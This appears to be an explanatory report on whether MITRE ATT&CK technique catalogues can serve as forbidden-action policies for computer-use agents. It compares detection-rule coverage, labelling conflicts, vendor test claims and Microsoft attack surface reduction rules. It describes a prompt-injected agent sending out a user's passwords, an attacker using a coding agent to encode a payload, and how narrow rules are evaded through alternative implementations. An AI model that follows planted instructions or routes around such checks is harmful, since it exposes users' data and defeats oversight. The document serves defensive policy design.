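# Catalogues of attacker techniques as a source of forbidden actions for computer-use agents

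## What a catalogue of attacker techniques contains, and what a rule for an agent must decide

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what intruders do on computers and networks. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the United States government, compiles it from reports of real intrusions and arranges the entries by what the intruder wanted and how they tried to get it. Security teams use the catalogue as a common vocabulary and write detection rules from it. A detection rule is a pattern that software compares with a computer's recorded activity. If they match, the software raises an alert or blocks the activity.

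Some of that activity now comes from computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer for a user through the screen, the command line or both. An agent that can run commands can do most of what an intruder can do, whether by mistake, on the orders of a malicious user, or because somebody has planted text that misleads it. Its operator therefore needs to specify what it must not do. ATT&CK is a possible source of such rules because it describes hundreds of methods, nearly all with evidence that a real attacker used them. Whether its entries can serve as rules depends on what they contain and what a rule for an agent must decide.

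### Tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures

ATT&CK began as an internal tool at MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, describes exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known intruders on a section of the organisation's own network while another team tried to detect them from recorded activity. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours. MITRE made the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

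A tactic is the intruder's goal, such as obtaining passwords or keeping access after a restart. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of that method. A procedure is one concrete way a particular intruder carried out the method.

One of the tactics is Stealth, which covers methods of escaping notice. One of its techniques is Obfuscated Files or Information. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) defines this as making a file hard to discover or analyse by encrypting, encoding or otherwise obscuring its contents. The sub-technique Encrypted/Encoded File includes the use of Base64, a standard scheme that rewrites any file as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse Base64, but the rewritten file no longer contains the byte sequences that a simple scanner looks for.

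The procedures come last, as a long list of named groups, malicious programs and campaigns. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), the entry for the sub-technique, records that the attackers in the 2025 Poland wiper attacks (a wiper is a program that destroys data) used a Base64-encoded ZIP archive to prevent analysis of its contents. A separate entry, MITRE's *certutil* (2017), records that they then decoded the archive with certutil, a command-line tool that comes with Windows for managing security certificates. Decoding is a different technique from encoding, and real procedures often span several techniques in this way.

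MITRE released the current edition, version 20, on 13 October 2026. Its largest part covers enterprise systems, meaning office networks and cloud services, and contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Smaller parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. A year earlier the enterprise part had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), so the list is growing slowly.

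The techniques come with advice for defenders. The enterprise part has 44 mitigations, which are measures that can stop a technique from working. It also has 703 detection strategies, almost one for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Each strategy outlines how a defender might notice the technique. Each of the 1,770 analytics adapts a strategy to one kind of system, with the logs to read and some settings for each organisation to fill in.

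To mitigate obfuscated files, MITRE suggests antivirus software, periodic checks of places where attackers hide data, user training, and Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules, which are Windows settings that block certain behaviours. None of these mitigations forbids people to encode files, which would be the obvious rule if the entry were read as a prohibition.

### How MITRE chooses entries, and what the choice leaves out

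MITRE now adds a technique to its catalogue only if someone has seen it in a real attack. MITRE's *Contribute*, its guidance for proposing entries, excludes techniques that are hypothetical, have worked only in a laboratory, or are known only from red-team exercises, in which testers attack an organisation with its permission. Older guidance by Strom and colleagues allowed some published offensive research, on the ground that attackers tend to adopt it, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still describes that practice. Some current entries may therefore have been accepted under the older standard.

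The evidence requirement helps anyone looking for forbidden actions, because it keeps out hypothetical dangers. But it also leaves gaps, because most incidents that organisations discover never become public, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge. They also had fewer reports to work from for Linux and Mac systems than for Windows. MITRE adds a new method only after an attacker has used it and somebody has written about it, in updates that come roughly twice a year.

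ATT&CK deals with external adversaries, so it leaves out harm done without an intruder, which is a larger omission when writing rules for an agent. An agent that misreads its instructions and deletes the wrong customer's records has not broken in anywhere, and nobody wanted the result. The deletion might still resemble an entry in the catalogue, but the entries depend on the intruder's goal. In an example from Strom and colleagues, deleting files to hide traces and deleting files to destroy them are separate techniques under different tactics. An agent that clears a temporary folder because the disk is full also deletes files, but for neither reason.

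### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain why in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*: traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the routes of attack that AI opens up. ATLAS uses the structure of ATT&CK but has tactics of its own, such as AI Model Access, the goal of getting some level of access to an AI model (MITRE 2020, data file). Its standard of evidence also differs, since it accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as observed attacks, according to MITRE's ATLAS fact sheet.

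A single incident can fall under both catalogues. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the page then sends the user's saved passwords to a stranger's server. Planting the instructions is an attack on an AI system and belongs to ATLAS. Taking the passwords and sending them out is the kind of behaviour ATT&CK covers, and a list of forbidden actions would have to name it, since the agent performs it. The boundary between the catalogues is not exact, because version 20 of ATT&CK added some techniques that MITRE describes as AI-focused or AI-enabled.

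### Where software can check an agent's action

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A program passes the user's request to an AI model, along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the details of its use, such as a command to run, a file to write or a point on the screen to click. The program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. A long task can take hundreds of rounds.

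The earliest check is on the request, when software or the model itself can refuse the whole task before anything has happened. But the individual steps do not exist yet, and a request to "tidy up this server" could lead to a harmless sequence of commands or a ruinous one.

An action policy is a set of rules that decides, before an agent's action takes effect, whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. The natural point to apply one is after the model has proposed a tool call, when there is a specific action to judge, together with the conversation that led to it. But the text of a call may reveal little about its effects. A call that runs a build script shows the script's name but not the fifty programs the script will start, and a call that clicks the mouse gives only a pair of coordinates.

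The last place is the operating system, where software can observe the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make, whichever tool the agent used. File permissions work at this level, and so does endpoint detection, which is software that records activity on a computer and compares it with rules for suspicious behaviour. But the reason for an action is usually missing. A program that an agent starts commonly runs under the user's account, and in the log it can look like something the user did.

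Much of the detection material in ATT&CK is best suited to monitoring at the operating-system level. The data it lists for defenders to collect includes process creation, command execution and file access, but not the user's request to an AI model or the model's reasoning about it. A rule that checks the agent's tool calls instead can take the conversation into account, but it cannot detect some of the effects of those calls.

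### One technique as a pattern: the certutil rule

Sigma is an open text format for detection rules, and also the name of a public collection of them. A converter must translate a Sigma rule into the query language of an organisation's monitoring product before the rule can run.

*File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE* (Roth, Ribeiro and Bencherchali, 2019) is a short rule for the encoding half of the example above. Besides managing certificates, certutil can convert a file to Base64, and attackers like it because it is already on the machine. The rule checks one log, which records each program that Windows starts, and fires when an entry meets two conditions. First, the program's file name must end in certutil.exe, or the original name stored inside the file must be CertUtil.exe. Second, the command line must contain the option for encoding.

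*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) uses the same rule to explain the format and reduces it to the formula (P1 OR P2) AND P3, where P1 and P2 are the two ways of recognising the program and P3 is the encoding option. The paper also points out that a rule like this is applied to each record independently of the one before it. So whether the rule matches does not depend on what the file contained, who wanted it encoded, or where it went afterwards.

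The formula does not distinguish attackers from administrators. Roth and colleagues rate the rule as medium in severity, note that legitimate use of the encoding function will trigger it, and advise users to add filters. They do not list the legitimate uses, but the security vendor ManageEngine's documentation for a related rule, *Suspicious File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE*, mentions encoding files for backup, for transport and for use in scripts. An agent might well do any of these ordinary chores for its user.

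Rule writers can narrow the pattern by adding context. A companion rule, detection.fyi's *File In Suspicious Location Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE*, also requires the command line to mention one of several folders, including the Windows temporary directories and the user's desktop, and its severity is high. Watching these folders makes sense because an intruder often has to work wherever the account can write. But many people also keep the files they are working on there, so an agent will use those folders too.

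MITRE's *Behavior-chain detection for T1132.001 Data Encoding* (2025) describes a Windows analytic that detects an encoding command, including certutil's, followed by outgoing network traffic, by default within ten minutes. Its adjustable settings include a minimum ratio of data sent to data received, for example four to one, and a list of legitimate tools that routinely encode data, which each organisation has to compile for itself. The combination of encoding and traffic is much stronger evidence of an attack than encoding alone, but it is only complete once the traffic has begun. A policy that must allow or block the encoding command before it runs therefore cannot use it.

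The technique label is also less certain than it looks. Roth and colleagues tag their rule with Obfuscated Files or Information, under Stealth. The catalogue's entry for certutil puts the encoding of collected data under Archive via Utility, a way of gathering data before taking it out. The analytic just described belongs to a technique for disguising an intruder's communications. The same command therefore appears in three places in the catalogue, under three goals, and the correct one depends on what the person running it was trying to do.

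### Allow, refuse or ask

The catalogue does not have to resolve this for its original purpose, because an alert comes during or after the action and a person then works out what the action meant. Strom and colleagues also warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that not every behaviour in it should raise an alert. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. It is in the catalogue because intruders run it to find out where they are on a network. Support staff often run it to fix connections, and logging that use is probably enough.

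They make a similar point about Valid Accounts, the technique of working through a legitimate user's account. Without further context, using an account is little evidence of an attack. The problem is worse for an agent, which normally works through an account that somebody has given it. If the entry were made a prohibition, it would forbid everything the agent does through that account.

An action policy has to decide on each action in its context, before the action takes effect. If a developer asks an agent to put a certificate into a configuration file that accepts only text, the policy should allow the agent to encode the certificate. If the agent has just read a page from an unknown website and starts encoding a folder of customer records without a request from the user, it seems right to refuse, or at least to ask the user. Both actions fall under the same catalogue entry and match the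 same certutil rule.

The consequences of a mistake also change when a rule refuses actions instead of raising alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent corresponded to real attacks. Another 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a business justification. Those alerts took up analysts' time, but if the same rules had refused the actions, about half of their matches would have stopped justifiable work.

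Asking a person for permission is sometimes a safe middle course, but it interrupts them, and people who face many such questions may start to approve them without reading. It also assumes that the person is not the attacker. Among the procedures for encoded files, MITRE lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, encode an attack payload in Base64. A permission prompt would have gone to the attacker. The stated reason for the encoding was to get around restrictions on which characters the payload could contain, which is much the same reason that the developer with the certificate has.

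The catalogue can still be a useful source, but somebody has to decide what an agent may do, and there is little academic work on how to make that decision. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 papers that apply ATT&CK. The largest groups are on threat intelligence, the study of who attacks and how (126 papers), and threat hunting, the search for intruders who have slipped past the defences (73). The review's research areas do not include deciding in advance what a legitimate user or program may do.

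### Coverage, conflict and upkeep

The published attempts to turn attacker techniques into rules, for ordinary computers and for agents, can be compared on three points. One is coverage, the share of a catalogue's techniques for which at least one rule exists. Coverage is easy to count, but it is also easy to overrate. For example, the certutil rule counts towards Obfuscated Files or Information, but it recognises only one option of one program. It would not have matched the recorded use of certutil in the Polish attacks, which was for decoding. Strom and colleagues call it unrealistic to cover every technique. They say the same of covering every procedure within a technique, because nobody knows all the procedures in advance. Interpreting a published coverage figure therefore requires checking what the rules behind it match.

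A rule conflicts with legitimate work to the extent that it catches dual-use actions, which intruders perform but administrators and developers do too. The usual measure is false positives, cases where a rule fires on activity that is not an attack. For agents, the measure also has to include tasks that fail because of a refusal and questions that interrupt the user, and figures for these are harder to find than alert counts.

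Upkeep means keeping existing rules correct. Programs change, and organisations adopt new tools that match old patterns. Each known legitimate case tends to need an exception, a clause that stops the rule from firing on it. The catalogue also changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The certutil rule's label had to change from Defense Evasion to Stealth, although its pattern stayed the same.

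## Four endpoint rule sets compared with the catalogue

Coverage is the easiest of the three points to study from outside, because companies that sell endpoint detection label most of their rules with ATT&CK techniques, and some publish the rules. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) used these labels in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* to measure how much of the catalogue working products cover and to examine whether that figure is a useful measure of security.

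The researchers took the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of the public Sigma collection, as they stood in October 2022. They excluded rules with no ATT&CK label and, for the commercial products, rules that the vendor had marked as obsolete or unfinished. That left 867 rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk, 473 from Elastic and 2,195 from Sigma. They compared the labels with the 191 enterprise techniques in version 11 of the catalogue. They did not count sub-techniques, because the vendors did not commonly use them as labels.

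### Half of the catalogue, or a quarter

According to the labels on their rules, Carbon Black covers 105 techniques (55 per cent), Splunk 100 (52 per cent), Elastic 92 (48 per cent) and Sigma 151 (79 per cent). Virkud and colleagues report Sigma separately because hundreds of people contribute to it and its rules may not all go through the same quality checks.

The count treats a covered technique the same whether it has one rule or many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, the technique of running malicious code through a trusted program. Roughly one technique in ten had a single rule. Some rules also count toward several techniques. One Splunk rule, which matches when any of several Windows services starts the command shell PowerShell, has six technique labels, so it alone would give a product six covered techniques.

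Vendors also score their rules to help analysts decide which alerts to read first. A severity score estimates the damage if the attack is real, a confidence score estimates how likely an alert is to mean an attack, and a risk score combines the two. No vendor in the study publishes all three. The table shows the share of the 191 techniques that still had a rule after the researchers removed every rule scored below "high".

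| Product | All rules | High risk only | High severity only | High confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 55% | no score | 46% | no score |
| Splunk | 52% | 25% | no score | 46% |
| Elastic | 48% | 26% | 26% | no score |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage depends on rules that the vendors rate as low or medium risk. Carbon Black has no risk score, but it loses much less coverage when its rules are filtered by severity. Sigma's coverage also falls when its less critical rules are removed. Each vendor uses its own judgement to assign scores, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

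Removing the rules with low or medium confidence reduces Splunk's coverage only from 52 to 46 per cent, so few of the techniques it covers depend entirely on rules that their writers doubted. The big drop comes when the score includes severity. An analyst with too many alerts has good reason to leave the less damaging behaviour until last. But someone choosing which actions an agent should refuse would care at least as much about confidence, because a wrong refusal stops legitimate work however serious the suspected attack was.

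The three vendors have similar priorities. When Virkud and colleagues ranked techniques by their share of each product's rules, the correlation between any two rankings was between 0.63 and 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. But the agreement varies by tactic. All three products had rules for 11 of the 13 techniques under Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining higher rights on a system. Impact, the tactic of destroying data and disrupting systems, also had 13 techniques. Twelve of them had a rule in at least one product, but only one had a rule in all three. An agent's most damaging mistakes would probably resemble entries under Impact, where the contents of a borrowed list would depend heavily on which product it came from.

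### Techniques without a rule

Fifty-three of the techniques, or 27.7 per cent, had no rule in any commercial product. To find out why, three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each one and agreed on the likely reasons. A technique could have more than one. Most of the reasons fall into three groups.

The most common reason was that no detection method works well. This applied to 21 techniques, and MITRE itself warns of the problem for 14 of them. One example is Execution Guardrails, in which a malicious program first checks that it is running on the intended victim's machine. MITRE suggests monitoring for commands that gather system information, but the check varies by attacker, and a rule broad enough to catch it would easily produce false positives.

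Other techniques take place where endpoint software cannot monitor them. Thirteen involve systems other than the monitored computer. In Compromise Infrastructure, for example, the attacker takes over cloud servers or similar resources, and the suggested way to detect this is to scan the internet. Another eight take place on third-party platforms, for example when an attacker studies an organisation's social media accounts.

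Nine techniques depend on what each customer runs. In Steal Application Access Token, for example, an attacker takes the digital keys that let programs use online services without a password. It is difficult for the vendor to write a general rule against this because it does not know which services each customer uses or where the keys are.

Among the smaller groups, nine techniques had advice too vague to turn into a rule, and four were techniques that a defender can recognise only by linking a chain of events. The researchers found no reason for two of the 53. All these explanations are inferences from MITRE's text, and the vendors may have had other, unpublished reasons.

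The explanations also concern software that monitors a computer, and not all of them apply to agents. An operator who gives an agent access to three online services knows which three they are and can write rules about their keys. Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure is one of the four techniques that need a chain of events, but if an agent changes cloud servers through a tool call, a check on its calls can catch the change even though no office computer would record it. The first reason still applies, because agents constantly gather information about the system they are working on, and a rule against Execution Guardrails would fire on them as readily as on anything else.

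### One behaviour, several labels

Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors use the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues tested this by searching the commercial rules for named threats, such as malware, attacker groups and known software flaws. They found 37 threats in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared any technique label, and for only one did the products' labels match completely.

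The criminal group FIN7 appears in all three sets. Splunk's rules for it have nine technique labels, Elastic's have three and Carbon Black's have two, with no label in common. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because FIN7 does many things and each vendor may have written rules about different ones. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their closer comparisons of individual rules are better evidence.

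Several attackers have misused nslookup, a standard program for looking up internet addresses. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that matches when somebody runs it with certain options. The two lists are almost the same, except that Splunk's has one more option. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, the tactic of communicating with machines the attacker has taken over. Splunk labels its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under the tactic of taking data out. From the same log entry, an analyst using Elastic would conclude that somebody was controlling the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would conclude that somebody was stealing data from it. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable.

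As with certutil, the right label depends on a purpose that a single action seldom shows. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) built a system that links recorded events into a graph of cause and effect, and asked language models to name the technique. Over 347 simulated attacks on Linux, the best model they could run locally included the right technique in its first five guesses 66.57 per cent of the time. A leading commercial model scored 24 to 28 percentage points higher. The models also did much better with the graph than with the raw log, so context helps, but most detection rules match isolated events.

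When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member said that the inconsistent labelling might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. The researchers accept this for experienced analysts, who can read the rule behind the label, but they object to coverage scores, which count only the labels.

### Why a covered technique is not a stopped technique

Even if every rule is labelled correctly, a technique that has a rule can still succeed, because the rule may recognise only one way of carrying it out, as the certutil rule does. Virkud and colleagues describe a basic mismatch between attackers and detection rules, which operate at the level of procedures, and buyers, who compare products at the level of techniques. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers often read 90 per cent coverage as "90% secure".

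MITRE's guidelines advise against this, warning users not to shout "Bingo" when they cover a technique. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, has proposed a different measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains it using Windows scheduled tasks. These start a program at a set time, and attackers use them to keep their programs running. Someone can create a task through PowerShell, with a dedicated command-line program, from a prepared task file, or by changing the Windows registry directly, and each method leaves different traces.

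Feffer calls each such route an implementation, a distinct way of carrying out a technique, defined by the steps and system interactions it needs. An implementation is broader than a procedure because it ignores details such as which group used which file name. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules can detect two, a conventional chart would mark the technique as covered, but its implementation coverage is 2/8.

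Feffer adds two measures of the rules' quality. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid a match, and it is low when a rule depends on something the attacker can choose, such as a file name. Precision is how well the rule separates malicious from harmless activity. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a system interaction that no attacker can avoid may also occur constantly in normal use. A rare file name is strong evidence of an attack, but an attacker can change it easily.

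A rule also depends on the log it is applied to. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has published a method for scoring logs on criteria that include how precise their data are, how much data they generate, and how many implementations of a technique they can reveal. An organisation can therefore have a well-written rule but too little data for it to match.

Two case studies from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense apply the new measures to real rules. The first examined 144 Sigma rules that read Windows security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels did not show the depth or quality of their coverage. The second, on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in the implementations covered and weaknesses in the rules' robustness and precision.

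Volt Typhoon, a group working for the Chinese state, is a hard case for any set of rules. CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* describes its intrusions. The group went unnoticed at one electricity and water utility for more than 300 days, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a note on press coverage of the attack. In the same note, a MITRE analyst says that the group's avoidance of custom tools affects how defenders can detect it. Agents also do much of their work with programs already on the machine, so a rule has to distinguish forbidden uses of an ordinary program from permitted ones.

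### What a test score of 100 per cent can mean

MITRE also tests endpoint products against simulated attacks, which should be better evidence than counting labels. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the four rounds held between 2018 and 2022. In each round, testers installed the products in a controlled environment and repeated the methods of one or two known attacker groups, step by step. The number of products rose from 12 in the first round to 30 in the fourth.

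For each step, MITRE records how specifically the product identified the activity. The lowest level that counts as visible is telemetry, where the product logs the event without marking it as malicious or raising an alert. Higher levels require the product to mark the event as malicious, then to identify the attacker's goal, and finally to identify the technique as well. In later rounds, MITRE added separate protection tests to record whether the product blocked the attack and at which step.

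Vendors' advertising tends to omit these distinctions. After the round based on FIN7 and a related group, Carbanak, the vendor CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent detection coverage across all 20 steps. Those steps consisted of 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues point out that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. It raised an alarm for the other 64, or 37 per cent. Other vendors' claims had similar problems. A more recent banner on CrowdStrike's *Detection Coverage with Falcon Next-Gen SIEM* advertises "100% detection. 100% protection" in a MITRE evaluation, with no unit for either number.

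Shen and colleagues also object to treating all steps as equal, as a percentage of steps detected does. In one simulated attack, a trusted Windows program loaded a malicious file that the attackers had downloaded, and most of the later steps depended on this one. A product that missed it would struggle to connect the later activity with the earlier preparation. In another step, a word processor loaded a different malicious file, and a product that missed this could still have connected the other steps.

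Coverage is weaker in ordinary organisations than in a test, because nobody has prepared the environment. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports figures from the vendor CardinalOps on SIEMs, which collect logs from a whole organisation and run detection rules on them. On average, the SIEMs had rules for 21 per cent of techniques, less than half the share covered by any of the four published sets. An average of 13 per cent of the rules could never fire, because of faults such as missing log fields. Markovic's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of the 14,652 detections in a later review needed fixing. Vendors have an interest in finding such gaps, but the faults are plausible and easy to check.

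### What the catalogue is good for

The catalogue is still useful for describing attacks. Virkud and colleagues call it invaluable for organising them and recommend it for explaining an alert. A rule's text shows what matched, and the technique label helps an analyst see why an attacker might have done it and where it could fit in a longer intrusion. The practitioners at the risk-assessment company also found that ATT&CK helped them explain incidents, but not predict them.

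Shared names also let people combine what they know. Lupinacci and colleagues cite the compromise of SolarWinds, whose network-management software attackers used to get into many of its customers' networks. Victims already had traces of the intrusion in their logs, but investigators put together the list of techniques only months later, by comparing reports from several companies by hand. They could do this because the catalogue gave them common terms for more than 70 techniques.

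Labels also help find gaps. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections, including one of MITRE's own. The zeros in such a table are more useful than the positive counts, which may reflect only one narrow rule. A zero shows a defender which technique to ask the vendor about, though sometimes the vendor has simply used another label.

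Feffer's measure itself starts from the catalogue. The Center used a language model to break down ATT&CK's recorded procedures and a public library of small attack tests into implementations. Its software then analyses Sigma rules to determine which implementations they can detect. The catalogue can therefore support better measurement, but someone still has to turn each technique's description into a list of specific actions.

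### A forbidden list that claims to cover the catalogue

If a company says that its list of forbidden actions for computer-use agents covers 80 per cent of ATT&CK, this means that the list forbids at least one action under each covered technique. Creating a scheduled task would count as covered even if the list forbade only one way of doing it. An agent with no hostile intentions could still use another way, since agents often try a second method when the first fails. A buyer would learn more from the number of known implementations that the list forbids, and from a test of whether the prohibitions take effect.

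A very high coverage figure should also worry the buyer, because some techniques lack good rules when legitimate work involves the same actions. One of the 53 techniques that no commercial product covered is Search Victim-Owned Websites, in which attackers read an organisation's own site for useful information. An agent preparing for a sales meeting does the same thing. A detection vendor can add a noisy rule at low priority, and analysts can ignore it. A forbidden list can do something similar only if it logs the action or asks the user instead of blocking it. The technique is then covered only in the sense that CrowdStrike's product covered the substeps it recorded without an alarm.

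Rules that their writers rated as high-confidence seem a better place to start. Splunk's high-confidence rules still covered 46 per cent of the catalogue. But the confidence scores were estimates for computers in general use, and Virkud and colleagues did not run any of the rules, so their study gives no false positive rate for people or agents.

Setting the policy by tactic or technique would also be unwise. If an operator refused everything labelled Exfiltration and only logged Command and Control, an agent that ran nslookup with one of the listed options would be stopped under Splunk's label and allowed under Elastic's. The operator has to decide about the action itself, and can keep the technique label to explain the decision afterwards.

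## Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules: blocking what administrators also do

Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules, the Windows settings that MITRE suggests against obfuscated files, can block an action before it takes effect, regardless of who requested it. Most endpoint rules instead raise an alert and leave the decision to an analyst. Microsoft's rules are the closest existing equivalent to a list of forbidden actions, and organisations have had years to learn the drawbacks of such a list.

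Microsoft's *Windows Defender Exploit Guard* (2017) introduced attack surface reduction rules with an update to Windows 10. The rules initially covered eight behaviours, five of them in Office programs. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* now lists 19 rules. One stops Word, Excel and other Office programs from starting another program, because malicious documents often do this to download and run malware. Others block programs that arrived by email, scripts that look obfuscated, and unsigned programs on a USB drive. None of these rules depends on identifying a particular piece of malware.

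Microsoft's current overview, *Attack surface reduction*, acknowledges that legitimate applications may also do what the rules block. In *Demystifying attack surface reduction rules*, Vasconcelos (2020), then a program manager at Microsoft, compares the rules to the airport limit on liquids, which applies to every passenger and implies no distrust of any of them. The comparison is imperfect because some businesses need what the rules forbid, while most passengers can do without a large bottle. Vasconcelos gives the example of Office macros, small programs stored inside documents. He calls them a "security nightmare", but Microsoft cannot just switch them off because millions of customers depend on them.

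### Data first, technique labels later

Microsoft does not appear to have derived the rules from ATT&CK. The 2017 announcement credits the company's research team and its Intelligent Security Graph, a store of threat data. Vasconcelos writes that Microsoft used data on the areas attackers hit most often. Neither source mentions ATT&CK. Someone at Microsoft may still have consulted it, but the public evidence suggests the labels came later.

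MITRE lists the rules under a mitigation that it created on 11 June 2019, according to Y-Security's copy of the entry, *Behavior Prevention on Endpoint* (2019). The first rules had come out 20 months earlier. A table from CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists techniques for 13 of the rules and none for another three.

MITRE's *Behavior Prevention on Endpoint* often assigns a rule to a different technique than CISA does. One rule stops Office macros from calling Windows functions directly. CISA puts it under Malicious File, a way of getting a user to run something harmful, while MITRE puts it under Native API, the technique of using those functions. CISA lists no technique for the rule against ransomware, which MITRE puts under Data Encrypted for Impact.

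MITRE links the rules to 14 techniques, about 6 per cent of the 227 in the current edition. The commercial detection products that Virkud and colleagues studied covered around half of the catalogue. The rules probably cover less because few techniques involve an action that most organisations can do without.

### Audit, warn and block

An administrator can turn each rule off or set it to one of three active modes. In audit mode, the rule logs actions it would have blocked but allows them. In warn mode, it blocks the action and shows the user a notice that lets them lift the block for 24 hours. In block mode, the user can't lift the block. These modes roughly correspond to allowing, asking and refusing in an action policy.

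Microsoft recommends starting only three rules in block mode. It calls these standard protection rules, and users seldom notice them. The other 16 need testing in audit mode first. Microsoft's *Recommendations for deploying the latest attack surface reduction rules for maximum impact* (2019) describes how administrators read the audit log, find the business applications that the rule would have stopped, and add an exclusion for each one they need. They switch to block mode when those applications no longer appear in the log. Large organisations do this one group of machines at a time. CISA adds that administrators should return a rule to audit mode if it causes problems.

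Defender, the Windows security software that runs the rules, ignores any file or folder covered by an exclusion. An exclusion can apply to all the rules or just one. Microsoft maintains a built-in list of exclusions for its own core Windows and Office files, so customers only have to add exclusions for other software.

Defender lets an excluded file run even if its behaviour is malicious, and records nothing about it. The file and folder exclusions that an organisation has set for Defender's antivirus scanner do not apply to seven of the 19 rules, so a program exempted from scanning may still trigger one of them. Administrators need to keep maintaining the list of exclusions after every rule is live, because an application update can require a new one.

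### PsExec, WMI and Microsoft's own management software

PsExec is a Microsoft tool for running programs on another computer over a network. Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) is a part of Windows that lets software query and control a machine, including remotely. An administrator might use either to install a security fix on two hundred computers, and an intruder with an administrator's stolen password can use them to install malware on the same computers. One of the rules blocks processes started through PsExec or WMI commands in both cases.

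The rule conflicts with Configuration Manager, Microsoft's own product for managing an organisation's computers, because the client software on each computer needs the WMI commands that the rule blocks. Microsoft therefore warns customers to use the rule only if they manage their machines with a product such as Intune, its cloud-based alternative to Configuration Manager. Vasconcelos recommends enabling every rule possible, but gives this conflict as a clear case where an organisation should not enable one.

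Other software has the same problem. MITRE recommends the rule but notes that many legitimate tools run commands through WMI. CISA's *Disable or Monitor Execution of WMIC.exe* warns that disabling WMI could break Microsoft applications that depend on it. CISA's *Audit and Restrict PsExec* recommends removing PsExec where nobody needs it, and otherwise restricting it to the users who need it and monitoring them.

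Releases of the US Defense Department's configuration standard also differ on whether organisations must block processes created through PSExec and WMI or only audit them. Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must block process creations originating from PSExec and WMI* reproduces a release that requires blocking. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must audit process creations originating from PSExec and WMI* (2026) reproduces a different release, dated 17 February 2026, that requires only auditing, although the setting is still described there as blocking the processes.

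CISA's advice on PsExec bases the decision on who may run a tool rather than on which tools may run. This works for people with separate accounts, but less well for an agent that uses an administrator's account, because the agent also gets the administrator's permission to run the tool.

### Reading passwords from the logon process

The Local Security Authority Subsystem Service (LSASS) is the Windows process that checks users' identities when they sign in. Its memory can contain passwords, or scrambled forms of them that an attacker can also use. Another rule, one of the three standard ones, stops other processes from reading this memory but doesn't stop them from running.

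This rule is triggered very often. Many ordinary programs request more access to LSASS than they need, and when the rule blocks them, they request less and keep working. Some programs try to open every running process with full rights, even though they have no specific need for LSASS. Microsoft describes almost all of the resulting audit events as safe to ignore, and it lets administrators skip audit mode and start blocking on a small set of machines. The rule has no warn mode because users would receive too many notices about harmless activity.

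A single match by the PsExec rule can do more damage than thousands by the LSASS rule if it blocks the software that manages the computer. A count of false positives doesn't show this difference, so someone assessing a list of forbidden actions would also want to know what a legitimate program does after a refusal and whether it can still finish its job.

Even narrow rules conflict with some legitimate software. Microsoft lists a password synchronisation product from Quest as incompatible with the LSASS rule. It also knows of no legitimate business purpose for an Office program to inject code into another process, yet it lists two security products as incompatible with the rule that blocks this.

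The LSASS rule is also redundant on machines that use LSA protection, a Windows feature that guards the process directly. Microsoft recommends that feature and offers the rule to organisations that cannot turn it on. If a system can make the passwords inaccessible, it matters much less whether a rule blocks every attempt to read them.

### The update that deleted shortcuts

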